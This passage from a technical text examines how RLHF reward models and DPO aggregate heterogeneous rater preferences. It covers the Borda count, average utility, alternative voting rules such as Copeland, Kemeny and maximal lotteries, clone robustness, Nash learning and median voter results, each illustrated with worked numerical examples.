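Average utility is a natural standard for judging the Borda order. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a technical reason for choosing it. They divide raters into types and suppose that each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons then reveal a type's utilities only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine the types' utilities without the result depending on these arbitrary constants. This rules out maximising the utility of the worst-off type, for example. The obvious choice is to weight each person equally, which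 gives average utility, though the researchers accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters could report their utilities as numbers on a common scale, fitting rewards to those reports by least squares would give exactly the average utility of each response, because the mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of values. Rewards learned from comparisons rank responses by average utility only in some cases.

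Their Theorem 3.2 describes one such case. Each rater's utility for a response is the average over all raters plus a personal deviation. Suppose the deviations are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for every response. Suppose also that the difference between two deviations is as likely to be positive as negative and can be arbitrarily small. Then the fitted rewards rank responses by average utility.

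The proof compares two responses, A and B, where A has the higher average. Since their deviations follow the same distribution, A beats any third response at least as often as B does. A also beats B more than half the time. A therefore has the higher Borda score and, by the main theorem, the higher reward.

Normal and uniform deviations both meet the conditions, so the theorem covers much ordinary rater error. It doesn't cover cases where some responses are more divisive than others. In the Pell Grant example, the deviations are large and lopsided for the response that mentions the grant and zero for the other. Raters favor the response with the lower average utility.

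This can happen even when the majority does not oppose the option with the higher average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with an example in their Proposition 3.3. Suppose 100 raters value three responses as follows.

| Raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A majority of 60% prefers A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Every majority therefore agrees with the order of average utility, which is A, B, C. Now average the shares, counting a self-comparison as 0.5:

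- A scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57.
- B scores (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60.
- C scores (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33.

B has the highest Borda score, so it gets the highest reward, about 0.15 above A's. Yet A is worth more than twice as much as B on average and wins every majority vote. B scores higher than A because it beats C by a wide margin and because 40 raters put A last.

No method can recover average utility from such comparisons in every case, as a later section shows. Some of the gap between the two orders therefore comes from the data rather than the Bradley-Terry model.

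### How percentiles replace utilities

An identity in the 2023 paper shows that when all responses are equally likely to come up, the Borda score converts each rater's utilities to percentiles and averages them over all raters. A response's percentile for a rater is the percentage of possible responses that the rater likes less, counting ties as half.

A Borda score averages a response's wins across raters and opponents, and the two averages can be taken in either order. Averaging over opponents first gives the response's percentile in each rater's ranking.

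In the 100-rater example, the top response of three has a percentile of 5/6, the middle one 1/2 and the bottom one 1/6. Sixty raters rank A first and 40 rank it last, so its score is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/6 = 0.57, as before. Raising A's value to the 60 raters from 10 to 1,000 would not change the score.

Percentiles compress differences between extreme values. Suppose a rater's utilities for the possible responses roughly follow a bell curve. Moving from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises a response from the 50th percentile to about the 84th, a gain of about 34 points. Moving from two standard deviations above the mean to three gains only about 2 points, although utility rises by the same amount.

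This limits anyone's influence. A group of 10% of the raters can change a response's Borda score by at most 0.1, however strongly its members feel, but it can change the average utility by any amount unless the utility scale is bounded. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. If 90% of raters slightly prefer an accurate answer about a religion, and 10% consider it an outrage and give it a utility of −100, the 10% would decide the outcome under average utility but not under Borda score.

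The same limit is harmful when a minority really does have more at stake. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, all raters value one response at 0.5. 90% of them slightly favour a second response, which they value at 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The offensive response has the lower average utility, at −0.1 compared with 0.5, but it wins because its Borda score is about 0.53 and the alternative's is about 0.47.

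These two cases can look identical in the data. Whether the compression is a safeguard or an injustice depends on why the minority feels so strongly, which the picks don't show. A developer who suspects that a question affects a small group badly would have to find out some other way.

Borda scores also tend to reward compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which critics say gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of rater judging summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the highest Borda score, even though its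 average utility is 1 and the other two each average 1.33. The margin is only about 0.502 to 0.499, so it would make almost no difference under a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Direct preference optimization follows the same rule

Shirali and colleagues show that the proof also applies to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward r(y) with β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)). With unlimited data, ranking responses by the ratio of their new probability to their starting probability gives the Borda order.

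A related method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the Borda score itself as its objective. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang conclude that RLHF, DPO and IPO are equivalent without the penalty for leaving the starting policy. Each would then produce a policy that puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. With the penalty, the methods can produce different policies because they turn the same ranking of responses into different reward gaps.

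### The choice of comparisons can change the winner

A Borda score averages over opponents, so it depends on which opponents the developer supplies. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally common types of rater and three responses.

| Response | Utility to first type | Utility to second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each rater picks according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. X and Y almost tie, with Y preferred 50.2% of the time. Against Z, however, X wins 57% of the time and Y only 52%, so more comparisons with Z raise X's Borda score relative to Y's. If X and Y share the rest of the sampled responses equally, Y has the highest Borda score until Z makes up about 3.7% of the sample. Above that share, X has the highest score, even though Y still has the higher average utility.

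The ranking also depends on how noisy the raters' choices are. When all three responses are equally common, X has the highest score. If the choices become noisier, so that a utility gap of 2 has the effect that a gap of 1 had before, Y has the highest score instead.

This example relies on a near tie, so it doesn't show how often sampling matters. To find out, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much each political group valued each possible answer, then calculated Borda scores under different sampling distributions. For 306 questions, or 20%, at least one departure from equal sampling changed the ranking, and for 136, at least one changed the top choice. In half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

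One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third answer was the Borda winner under equal sampling, although no group ranked it first. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans, had the highest average utility. Moving 20% of the sampling probability was enough to change the Borda winner.

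The survey results suggest a real but limited problem. For four in five questions, no change in sampling altered the ranking. But survey answers form a short, fixed list, whereas a language model generates the responses in RLHF, and the developer may have little idea how often each kind of answer appears. The utilities were also estimates based on a model of how people choose. The 20% figure is therefore evidence that sampling can matter for real opinions, but it does not estimate how often sampling changes a reward model's ranking.

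### Learning the average from raters who agree

Shirali and colleagues also looked for a version of DPO that follows average utility. Such a version needs more information than an anonymous pool of picks provides. If the dataset links pairs of picks by the same rater, the developer can estimate how much the raters' utility gaps vary and partly correct the loss. In a small simulation with three types of rater, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average utility.

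The developer can recover the average utility gap between two responses exactly if someone from every type judges every pair. The developer keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree. A rater whose utility for Y exceeds their utility for X by d picks Y with odds of exp(d) to 1. If two raters choose independently, the odds that both pick Y rather than both pick X are the product of their separate odds, so the exponents add. The odds among the agreed picks therefore give the sum of the raters' utility gaps, and dividing by the number of raters gives the average.

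For X and Y in the table above, the gaps in favour of Y are −5 and +6. When the raters agree, the odds that they chose Y are exp(1), or 2.7 to 1, so the method correctly ranks Y as better on average. But they agree on fewer than one comparison in a hundred, and only when one of them picks the response they value much less. If each rater always chose their own favourite, they would never agree, and the method would provide no information about this pair.

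Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that leads the policy directly to the highest average utility must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3-8B language model on a public dataset of chatbot responses. The picks came from three types of simulated rater, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model matched average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and a DPO policy matched it on 67.4%. Training on picks that all three types agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. The gains are modest, and the experiment redrew the simulated picks for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

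They make a more practical suggestion, which is to fit a separate reward model for each type of rater, average the rewards, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons before running DPO. This uses all the data, but the developer has to know each rater's type and train several models instead of one.

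## Borda scoring compared with explicit voting rules

The Bradley-Terry fit puts Medium first in the five-rater example, although three of the five raters prefer Short. Other voting rules put Short first on the same comparisons, and a developer can adopt some of them with small changes to the labels or the loss. It is not obvious that doing so would be an improvement.

### Four alternatives

The Copeland rule counts majority wins, regardless of the size of each majority. Short beats both other answers, Medium beats Long, and Long beats neither, so the order is Short, Medium, Long.

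The Kemeny rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. The five raters make 15 comparisons. The ranking Short, Medium, Long contradicts four of them, because two raters put both Medium and Long above Short. Medium, Short, Long contradicts five, and every other ranking contradicts at least six, so the Kemeny ranking is also Short, Medium, Long. Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical, since ten responses have 3.6 million possible orders.

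Maximin scores each response by its worst head-to-head result. Short's worst share is 3/5, Medium's is 2/5 and Long's is 0, so Short wins again.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses instead of a ranking. Write m(A, B) = P(A, B) − P(B, A) for the margin of A over B. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution q,

Σ p(A) × q(B) × m(A, B) ≥ 0.

A random rater shown one response drawn from p and one drawn from q is at least as likely to prefer the response from p, whatever q is. John von Neumann's minimax theorem on two-player games guarantees that a distribution p with this property exists. In the five-rater example, p puts all its probability on Short.

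These four rules always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, but they can disagree when there isn't. Suppose seven raters rank three responses. Two rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 2. Copeland gives a three-way tie, with one win each. The Kemeny ranking is B, C, A, which overrides only the narrowest majority, A over B. Maximin also picks B, because B's lowest share of the raters in any pairwise comparison is 3/7, while A's and C's are 2/7. Borda picks B too, with 8 points to C's 7 and A's 6. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 3/7 each and C 1/7.

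The table also covers independence of clones, a property that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. It requires that adding near-copies of an option does not change which option wins, except that one copy may win in place of another. The entries assume that every rater compares every pair and that each response's score is a separate free parameter.

| Rule | Top answer, five raters | Unanimity | Always picks a Condorcet winner | Independence of clones | Majority cycles |
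|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Medium | Yes | No | No | Ranks by average share; an even cycle gives a tie |
| Copeland | Short | Yes | Yes | No | Often gives a tie |
| Kemeny | Short | Yes | Yes | No | Overrides whichever majorities cost the fewest contradictions |
| Maximin | Short | For the winner, but lower places can tie | Yes | Fails if the copies form a cycle among themselves | Picks the response with the mildest worst defeat |
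| Maximal lottery | Short | Yes; a response that everyone ranks below another gets no probability | Yes | Yes, for exact copies | Spreads probability over several responses |

How much the choice of voting rule matters depends on the raters' preferences. Liu and colleagues classify these by whether the Bradley-Terry model fits them, whether they contain a cycle, and whether there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats all the others. If the model fits exactly, all five rules put the same response first. If it doesn't fit but there is a Condorcet winner, only Borda can fail to put that winner first, even when the responses below it form a cycle. The choice among the other four rules matters only when there is no Condorcet winner.

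### Rules that work on pooled comparisons

A developer can estimate pairwise shares from a pool of anonymous picks, but not anyone's full ranking, and this rules out many familiar election methods. Positional scoring rules give an option a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Plurality voting, for example, gives one point for first place and none for any other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only positional scoring rule that a developer can compute from pairwise shares.

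The proof uses two electorates of two raters each. In the first, the raters rank the responses B, A, C and C, A, B. In the second, they rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both electorates, so the pooled data are identical. Yet A takes two second places in the first electorate and a first and a last place in the second, while B does the reverse. A scoring rule that uses only the pairwise shares must order A and B the same way in both electorates, which is possible only if a second place earns exactly the average of the points for a first and a last place. Applying this to any three neighbouring places on a longer ballot shows that points must fall by equal steps from each place to the next, which is the Borda count. Instant-runoff voting fails on the same example because it would eliminate A in the first electorate and B in the second.

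Copeland and maximin pass this test, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also show. Their version of maximin uses only majority wins, so it separates a Condorcet winner from the other alternatives but gives no further ranking. The usual version scores each alternative by its lowest share in any pairwise comparison, and it also works on pooled data. Kemeny and maximal lotteries also need only the pairwise shares.

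A developer could instead train a model to predict, for any pair of responses, what share of raters would prefer one to the other, and then choose a voting rule to aggregate the predictions. The developer could change the rule later without retraining the model.

### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

The simplest way to change the rule is to fit the Bradley-Terry model to majority labels instead of individual picks, which produces the Copeland order. Every share becomes 1 or 0. The Borda proof works for any shares, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their average new share, which is the fraction of majority contests each response wins. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalence with Copeland in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They conclude that, when every rater gives a complete ranking, the relabelled fit respects unanimity, puts a Condorcet winner first, and reproduces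 the majority ranking whenever the majorities form one.

In the five-rater example, the labels contain no disagreement at all, which means that only a penalty on large rewards keeps the gaps finite.

The main drawback of majority labelling is that a 51% majority produces the same label as a unanimous one. In the earlier example of a 60 to 40 split, ordinary fitting with β = 1 led to a policy that matched the split. After majority labelling, the policy's probability of giving the majority's choice can approach 100%, because nothing in the data prevents it. Xiao and colleagues propose a minimal requirement, preference matching, under which a policy should reproduce the raters' shares whenever some distribution matches them all. Ordinary fitting meets this requirement, but fitting to majority labels does not.

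Small panels also often misidentify the majority preference. If 60% of a population prefers Short to Medium, a random panel of three returns the opposite label 35% of the time, and a panel of nine does 27% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite Borda's failings. A second rater for every pair would double the cost of labelling, so they assume that exactly one rater judges each pair. The share of raters who prefer a given response in a pair is then already 1 or 0, so Borda and Copeland give the same ranking, and the fitted reward model ranks a Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one.

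But the "majority" on each pair is now one person. If one of the five raters is drawn at random for each of the three pairs, Short beats both rivals in the recorded labels 36% of the time, Medium does so 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. The fit matches the labels and still puts Medium first more often than Short.

It can also violate unanimity under this assumption. If the three labels form a cycle, all three responses get the same reward, even though the only label on each pair favours one of them. A neural network that learns from many similar prompts also probably averages their single labels, which would restore the original shares and therefore something like Borda scoring. The result is therefore a weak explanation of RLHF's success. Xiao and colleagues themselves call it "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets, and suggest majority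 labels for developers who collect several judgments per pair.

### Losses that imitate other rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the individual picks and change the loss. Write d for the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d). Their Soft Kemeny loss is

σ(−d / τ),

where τ is a small positive number. When the rewards agree with a pick, this loss is close to 0. When they contradict it, the loss is close to 1, however wide the gap. Adding it up over the dataset therefore counts contradicted picks, which is what the Kemeny rule minimises. In the five-rater example the total approaches 4 for the order Short, Medium, Long and 5 for Medium, Short, Long.

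The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss behaves differently because it penalizes a contradicted preference more as the gap between the two scores widens. All five raters prefer Medium to Long, which pushes those scores far apart. Ranking Short first would then put it far above Long, and the loss would be large on the comparisons from the two raters who prefer Long to Short.

Because the Soft Kemeny loss levels off, a small adjustment to the rewards barely changes it when they strongly contradict a pick, so the model gets almost no signal to correct its mistake. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps changing in such cases and still provides that signal.

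An and colleagues also propose a Soft Copeland loss,

−tanh[k × (σ(d / τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2) × d²,

where k controls how quickly the loss levels off and λ sets a small penalty on wide gaps. They prove that, for a single pair, the best gap favours the majority's choice. Copeland depends on the whole set of contests, though, and there the result is weaker than the name suggests. Their limit theorem counts how many responses a given response outranks in the fitted reward's own order, not how many majorities it wins among the raters. With a very sharp curve and a tiny penalty, the summed loss in fact counts contradicted picks again, so it leads to the Kemeny ranking. In the seven-rater cycle it would return B, C, A, where Copeland returns a tie.

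(Their overview of the rules also lists Kemeny as always choosing a Condorcet winner but not always a majority's first choice. With unrestricted rewards this can't be right, because a majority's first choice is a Condorcet winner.)

An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine options, with one free reward parameter per option. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley-Terry fit. When the choices came from a mixture of groups with different utilities, Soft Kemeny always satisfied the Condorcet criterion, while Bradley-Terry often violated it. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they used no language model and don't show whether the losses train well at scale.

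### Near-duplicate responses

Language models tend to give the same few answers in many wordings, so near-duplicates are a bigger problem in RLHF than in most elections. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to find.

Adding three paraphrases of Medium to the five-rater example changes the Borda winner from Medium to Short, if every rater is indifferent between the four versions and a tie counts as half a point. Short beats all five other answers on three ballots and none on the other two, which gives it 15 points. Each version of Medium gets 2.5 points from each rater who puts Short first (1 for beating Long and 1.5 for ties) and 3.5 from each of the other two, for a total of 14.5. With only one paraphrase, Medium would still lead by 9.5 to 9, and with two they would tie at 12. Medium's fitted reward is 0.31 higher than Short's in the original example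 but 0.08 lower with three paraphrases.

Copying Medium hurts Medium because each copy is one more opponent that Short beats by 3 to 2, while the copies only tie with each other. Copying Long helps Medium, since every copy adds five points to Medium's score and only three to Short's. If the developer samples pairs at random, Medium wins when Long makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and Short wins when Long makes up less.

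Copies can also change the winner under majority-based rules. In the seven-rater cycle, one extra copy of B breaks the Copeland tie in favour of A, which now wins two contests. Three extra copies change the Kemeny winner from B to A, because A's narrow majority over B counts four times. Exact copies don't change the maximin winner, but paraphrases can if raters disagree about how to rank them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer every version of B to A, but three versions of B form a cycle, each losing to another by two to one. A's lowest share in any contest is 40%, and every version of B has a lowest share of 33%, so A wins.

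Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn the idea into a requirement for reward models. A sufficiently close copy of a response should receive almost the same reward as the original, and adding it should leave all the other rewards almost unchanged. They prove that ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting fails this requirement and propose a weighted loss that meets it:

−Σ w(A) × w(B) × P(A, B) × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (λ/2) × Σ w(A) × r(A)².

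The weight w(A) is the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to A than to any other response in the dataset, and the second sum penalizes large rewards. In one illustration of the weights, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added very close to one of the corners with weight 0.375, it splits that corner's region with the original response, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

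The guarantee assumes that each rater's utility changes gradually between similar responses. A close copy then has almost the same pairwise shares as the original, and together they carry roughly the weight the original had alone. Adding the copy therefore hardly changes the loss or, as a result, the rewards. These follow a weighted Borda score, in which a win over a response from a crowded region counts for less. If Short, Medium and Long each represent a third of the space, the four versions of Medium share one third, and Medium wins as it did before the copying.

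However, the developer has to define the space. This means converting each response into a list of numbers called an embedding, usually with another language model, and then choosing a distance measure and the boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to these choices, which can determine the outcome. For example, Medium needs Long to have more than a fifth of the weight, and Long's weight depends on how much room the chosen space gives to long answers. An embedding could also place a correct answer next to a wrong one that differs by a single word. Raters would judge those two very differently, which breaks the assumption behind the proof.

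Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on the single prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. An ordinary reward model scored romantic descriptions highest on the original dataset but descriptions of art highest on a dataset with added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the average reward for each topic stayed about the same across the two datasets.

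The researchers built this case to illustrate the problem and say it doesn't show how common the problem is. They also acknowledge that the theory requires many comparisons of every pair, while in real datasets a response often appears in only one comparison. Grouping similar responses before fitting might help.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A maximal lottery can't come from maximising a reward, since in a cycle it has to spread probability in a way that no ranking prescribes. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on pairwise preferences instead. The developer fits a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of raters who prefer one to the other. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. The policy π then plays a game against an opponent policy π′. Each produces a response, and the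 preference model supplies the chance that a rater prefers the one from π. Training looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π, min over π′ of Σ π(A) × π′(B) × P(A, B).

The two shares for a pair add up to one, so P(A, B) equals 1/2 + m(A, B)/2. The policy's chance of winning is therefore 1/2 plus half its average margin. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage, and the highest chance of winning that a policy can guarantee is exactly 1/2. A policy that guarantees this has an average margin of at least zero against every opponent, which is the definition of a maximal lottery.

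The argument still holds when there are ties, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows. If indifferent raters choose at random, each tie counts on average as half a win for each response. Raters who tend to choose whichever response comes first would skew these counts, so the developer has to randomise the order.

Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the lottery when the list of responses is short. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so in practice the policy trains against successive versions of itself.

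In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. They generated 2,048 comparisons of three colours from preferences with the same pattern as the five-rater example. Standard RLHF trained the model to answer with the colour in Medium's position almost every time, while a method from the Nash learning family trained it to answer with the colour in Short's position. When the researchers removed the colour in Long's position, RLHF also switched to the majority's choice. When the preferences formed an even three-way cycle, the Nash method produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

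Practical versions of Nash learning also penalise both players for moving away from the starting policy, and this changes the target. The ideal policy then satisfies

π(A) = π₀(A) × exp(P(A, π) / τ) / Z,

where P(A, π) is the chance that a rater prefers A to a response from the policy itself, τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting policy produces Short, Medium and Long equally often. With τ = 0.01, the ideal policy almost always produces Short. With τ = 0.1, it produces Short 64% of the time, Medium 31% and Long 5%. With τ = 1, Medium is slightly more common than Short, at 37% against 36%.

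In Nash learning, a strong penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. Its opponents are then nearly random draws from the starting policy, and a response's chance of beating such a draw is its Borda score. Nash learning therefore departs from Borda only if the penalty is weak enough.

According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only rule for choosing distributions that satisfies the probabilistic counterparts of Arrow's main conditions. These lotteries also have a guarantee about average utility, which a later section covers. But they don't always randomise. If 51% of raters prefer a response to every alternative, it gets all the probability, and the responses the other 49% prefer get none. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy of a response can also change the result, however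 close the copy. If 50.1% of raters prefer a paraphrase to the winning original, the paraphrase takes all of the original's probability, which does no harm when the two mean the same thing.

### The case for Borda

Short wins under every majority rule, but two of the five raters rank it last, and none rank Medium last. If one policy has to serve all five people, Medium is a defensible choice. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda rewards this kind of broad acceptability. Copeland does not measure it, because it counts a 3 to 2 win the same as a 5 to 0 win.

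Borda is also easier to estimate. A response's score is its average result against random opponents, so a few dozen random comparisons per response give a usable estimate. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and the other rules require the majority winner of many individual pairs. When raters are almost evenly split on a pair, a few of them can flip the majority winner but barely change either response's Borda score. However, Borda gives raters an incentive to exaggerate, which a later section discusses.

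The best theoretical argument for Borda comes from Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), which weakens the independence condition that Borda violates. The weaker version lets the collective order of A and B depend on both how each voter orders them and how many options the voter ranks between them, a rough sign of how strongly the voter feels. Arrow's impossibility result then no longer holds. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition, Arrow's other conditions, equal treatment of voters and of options, a requirement that extra support help an option, and a mild consistency condition.

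In the earlier example, the collective order of Short and Medium flips when two of the five raters move Long from second place to last. Arrow's condition forbids this flip, but Maskin's allows it because those two raters no longer rank Long between Medium and Short.

This is a good argument for an election with a fixed list of candidates. It is weaker for reward models, because the number of responses between two others depends on what the developer happened to sample. Adding three paraphrases of Long would put four answers instead of one between Medium and Short on those two ballots. The Borda count would then show a stronger preference, even though neither rater's opinion had changed.

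## The median voter theorem and raters who differ along one scale

Arrow's theorem allows raters to hold any mixture of rankings, but many real disagreements are more limited. If raters disagree only about how long an answer should be, someone who wants 200 words will probably prefer 300 words to 400. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that when everyone's preferences follow this pattern, at least one option will not lose a majority vote against any other.

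### Black's theorem

When options lie along a line, a voter has single-peaked preferences if they like one point best, their peak, and prefer the nearer of any two options on the same side of it. The definition doesn't specify how they compare options on opposite sides, so two voters with the same peak can still disagree, as Miller (2014) points out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. For example, two raters might prefer the same answer length, but one might mind answers that are too long more than answers that are too short.

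Black's theorem is that, with an odd number of voters, the median peak beats every other option by majority vote. To prove it, take any option X to the left of the median peak. The median voter prefers the median peak to X. So does everyone whose peak lies further right, because for them the median peak lies between X and their own favourite. Together these voters are more than half. The mirror image of this argument covers options on the right. (With an even number of voters, every point between the two middle peaks is unbeaten, but there is usually no outright winner.)

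Majority cycles can't occur either. If three options formed a cycle, each voter's preferences over just those three would still be single-peaked, so one of them would beat the other two, which is impossible in a cycle. Longer cycles can't occur because, without ties, each would contain a cycle of three.

Majority voting therefore gives a transitive ranking. Arrow's theorem does not apply because preferences are restricted to single-peaked ones. Since the ranking has no cycles, some reward function agrees with the majority on every comparison.

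### The fitted reward can miss the median

A ranking of three options on a line is single-peaked unless it puts the middle option last. All five raters in the running example rank Medium first or second, so their preferences are single-peaked by length. Three raters have their peak at Short and two at Medium, so the median peak is Short, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts Medium first.

Feld and Grofman (1988) used the same pattern of five rankings in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space* to show that the Borda count can miss the median. They also proved that it finds the median if every point on the line is an available option and voters prefer the nearer of two options. Fitted rewards follow the Borda order under the conditions given earlier, so this result also applies to reward learning. The application to reward learning, the treatment of noisy raters and the word counts below are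 new calculations, not published results.

### Median, mean or neither

Suppose Short has 200 words, Medium 300 and Long 400. If the ideal length is 200 words for three raters and 320 for the other two, their rankings match those in the example. The median ideal length is 200 words and the mean is 248.

First let raters always pick the response closer to their ideal, and let the developer sample responses evenly by length over a range of W words. For a rater whose ideal is d words away from a response of length x, the responses that beat x are those within d words of the ideal. They fill a stretch of 2d words, so x loses to a fraction 2d/W of the responses. Averaging over raters gives

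Borda(x) = 1 − (2/W) × average distance from x to the raters' ideals.

The score falls linearly with the average distance, which is smallest at the median. Lengthening the response from 200 words to 201 brings it closer to two raters but further from three.

The calculation requires a range wide enough to contain all of these stretches. Extending the range past the outermost ideals, on each side, by the distance between them is enough, which here gives 80 to 440 words. With that range, a response of 200 words scores 0.73, one of 248 words scores 0.68, and one of 300 words scores 0.62. Short now beats Medium, although the raters' preferences are unchanged.

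In the original example, there was no response shorter than Short for the three raters who prefer it to reject. The same problem arises when lengths are sampled evenly from 200 to 440 words. As a response grows from 200 words towards 320, the other two raters' ideal, it loses comparisons with the first three raters only against shorter responses, but it gains comparisons with the other two against both shorter and longer ones. The gains outweigh the losses, so the Borda winner has 320 words. This is further from the raters' median ideal length than the mean is, and three of the five raters would prefer 200 words.

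Feld and Grofman describe a general pattern in which leaving out options moves the Borda winner away from the resulting gap. (Their example, with four voters at 0, two at 10 and one at 15, produces a tie when the options run only from 0 to 15. Moving the two voters at 10 to 9 gives the shift they describe.) If a developer's starting model rarely writes short answers, the data has this kind of gap.

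Now suppose raters are noisy. Let each rater's utility be minus the squared distance from their ideal, and let them pick according to the Bradley-Terry model. When utility gaps are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, so

Borda(x) ≈ constant − (1/4) × average squared distance from x to the raters' ideals.

The average squared distance from x to the raters' ideals equals (x − mean)² plus the variance of the ideals, so it is smallest at the mean. The constant includes everything that depends on the other responses, so uneven sampling no longer matters. Halpern and colleagues point out that pairwise shares reliably reveal average utility only under a linear relationship of this kind.

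With larger utility gaps, the winner is a weighted mean of the raters' ideals. A rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that they pick the winning response over a randomly sampled one, so raters whose choices are closer to 50–50 get more weight. Suppose that missing a rater's ideal length by 100 words lowers their utility by one unit and missing it by 200 words lowers it by four. The table shows the winning length in each case.

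| How raters pick | Lengths sampled evenly from | Length with the highest Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the closer response | 80 to 440 words | 200 (the median) |
| Always the closer response | 200 to 440 words | 320 |
| Noisily, with very small utility gaps | Any range | 248 (the mean) |
| Noisily, with the costs above | 80 to 440 words | About 249 |
| Noisily, with the costs above | 200 to 440 words | About 261 |

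Political scientists found the same contrast in elections. Hinich (1977) called the median voter result "an artifact" in the subtitle of *Equilibrium in spatial voting*. Enelow and Hinich (1984) found in *Probabilistic Voting and the Importance of Centrist Ideologies in Democratic Elections* that when voters choose partly by chance and may abstain, the best position for both candidates is a weighted mean of the voters' ideal positions.

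The mean comes from the squared-distance utility as well as the noise. If utility falls with plain distance instead, the same small-gap calculation gives the median. The result therefore depends on whether raters disproportionately dislike large misses, which their choices may not reveal.

The mean can also win without any noise. Feld and Grofman consider voters whose ideals lie along a line while the options spread evenly over a plane. This might happen if responses varied in length and formality but all raters wanted the same formality. The options a voter prefers to x then fill a circle instead of a line segment. The circle's area grows with the square of the distance between x and the voter's ideal, so the mean wins. With a third dimension, the winner in the example would have about 254 words. As the number of dimensions grows, the winning length approaches 260 words, halfway between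 the two groups of raters, regardless of each group's size. Actual responses differ in many ways, so the one-dimensional case is probably a poor guide to real reward models even when raters disagree only about length.

### Several scales at once

Black's theorem rarely holds when raters disagree along a second dimension. Suppose three raters care about both length and caution, and each prefers whichever response is nearer to their ideal combination. Their ideals form the corners of a triangle. Any response lies off at least one of the three lines that run through two corners. The point on that line nearest to the response is closer to both raters whose ideals are on the line, so they outvote the third. Every response therefore loses to some other one.

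In 1967, Charles Plott worked out when an unbeaten option exists. If the number of voters is odd and their ideals all differ, one voter's ideal must sit exactly at that option. The other ideals must form pairs, with the two in each pair on opposite sides of the option along a straight line through it. Moving one voter's ideal slightly usually breaks this symmetry.

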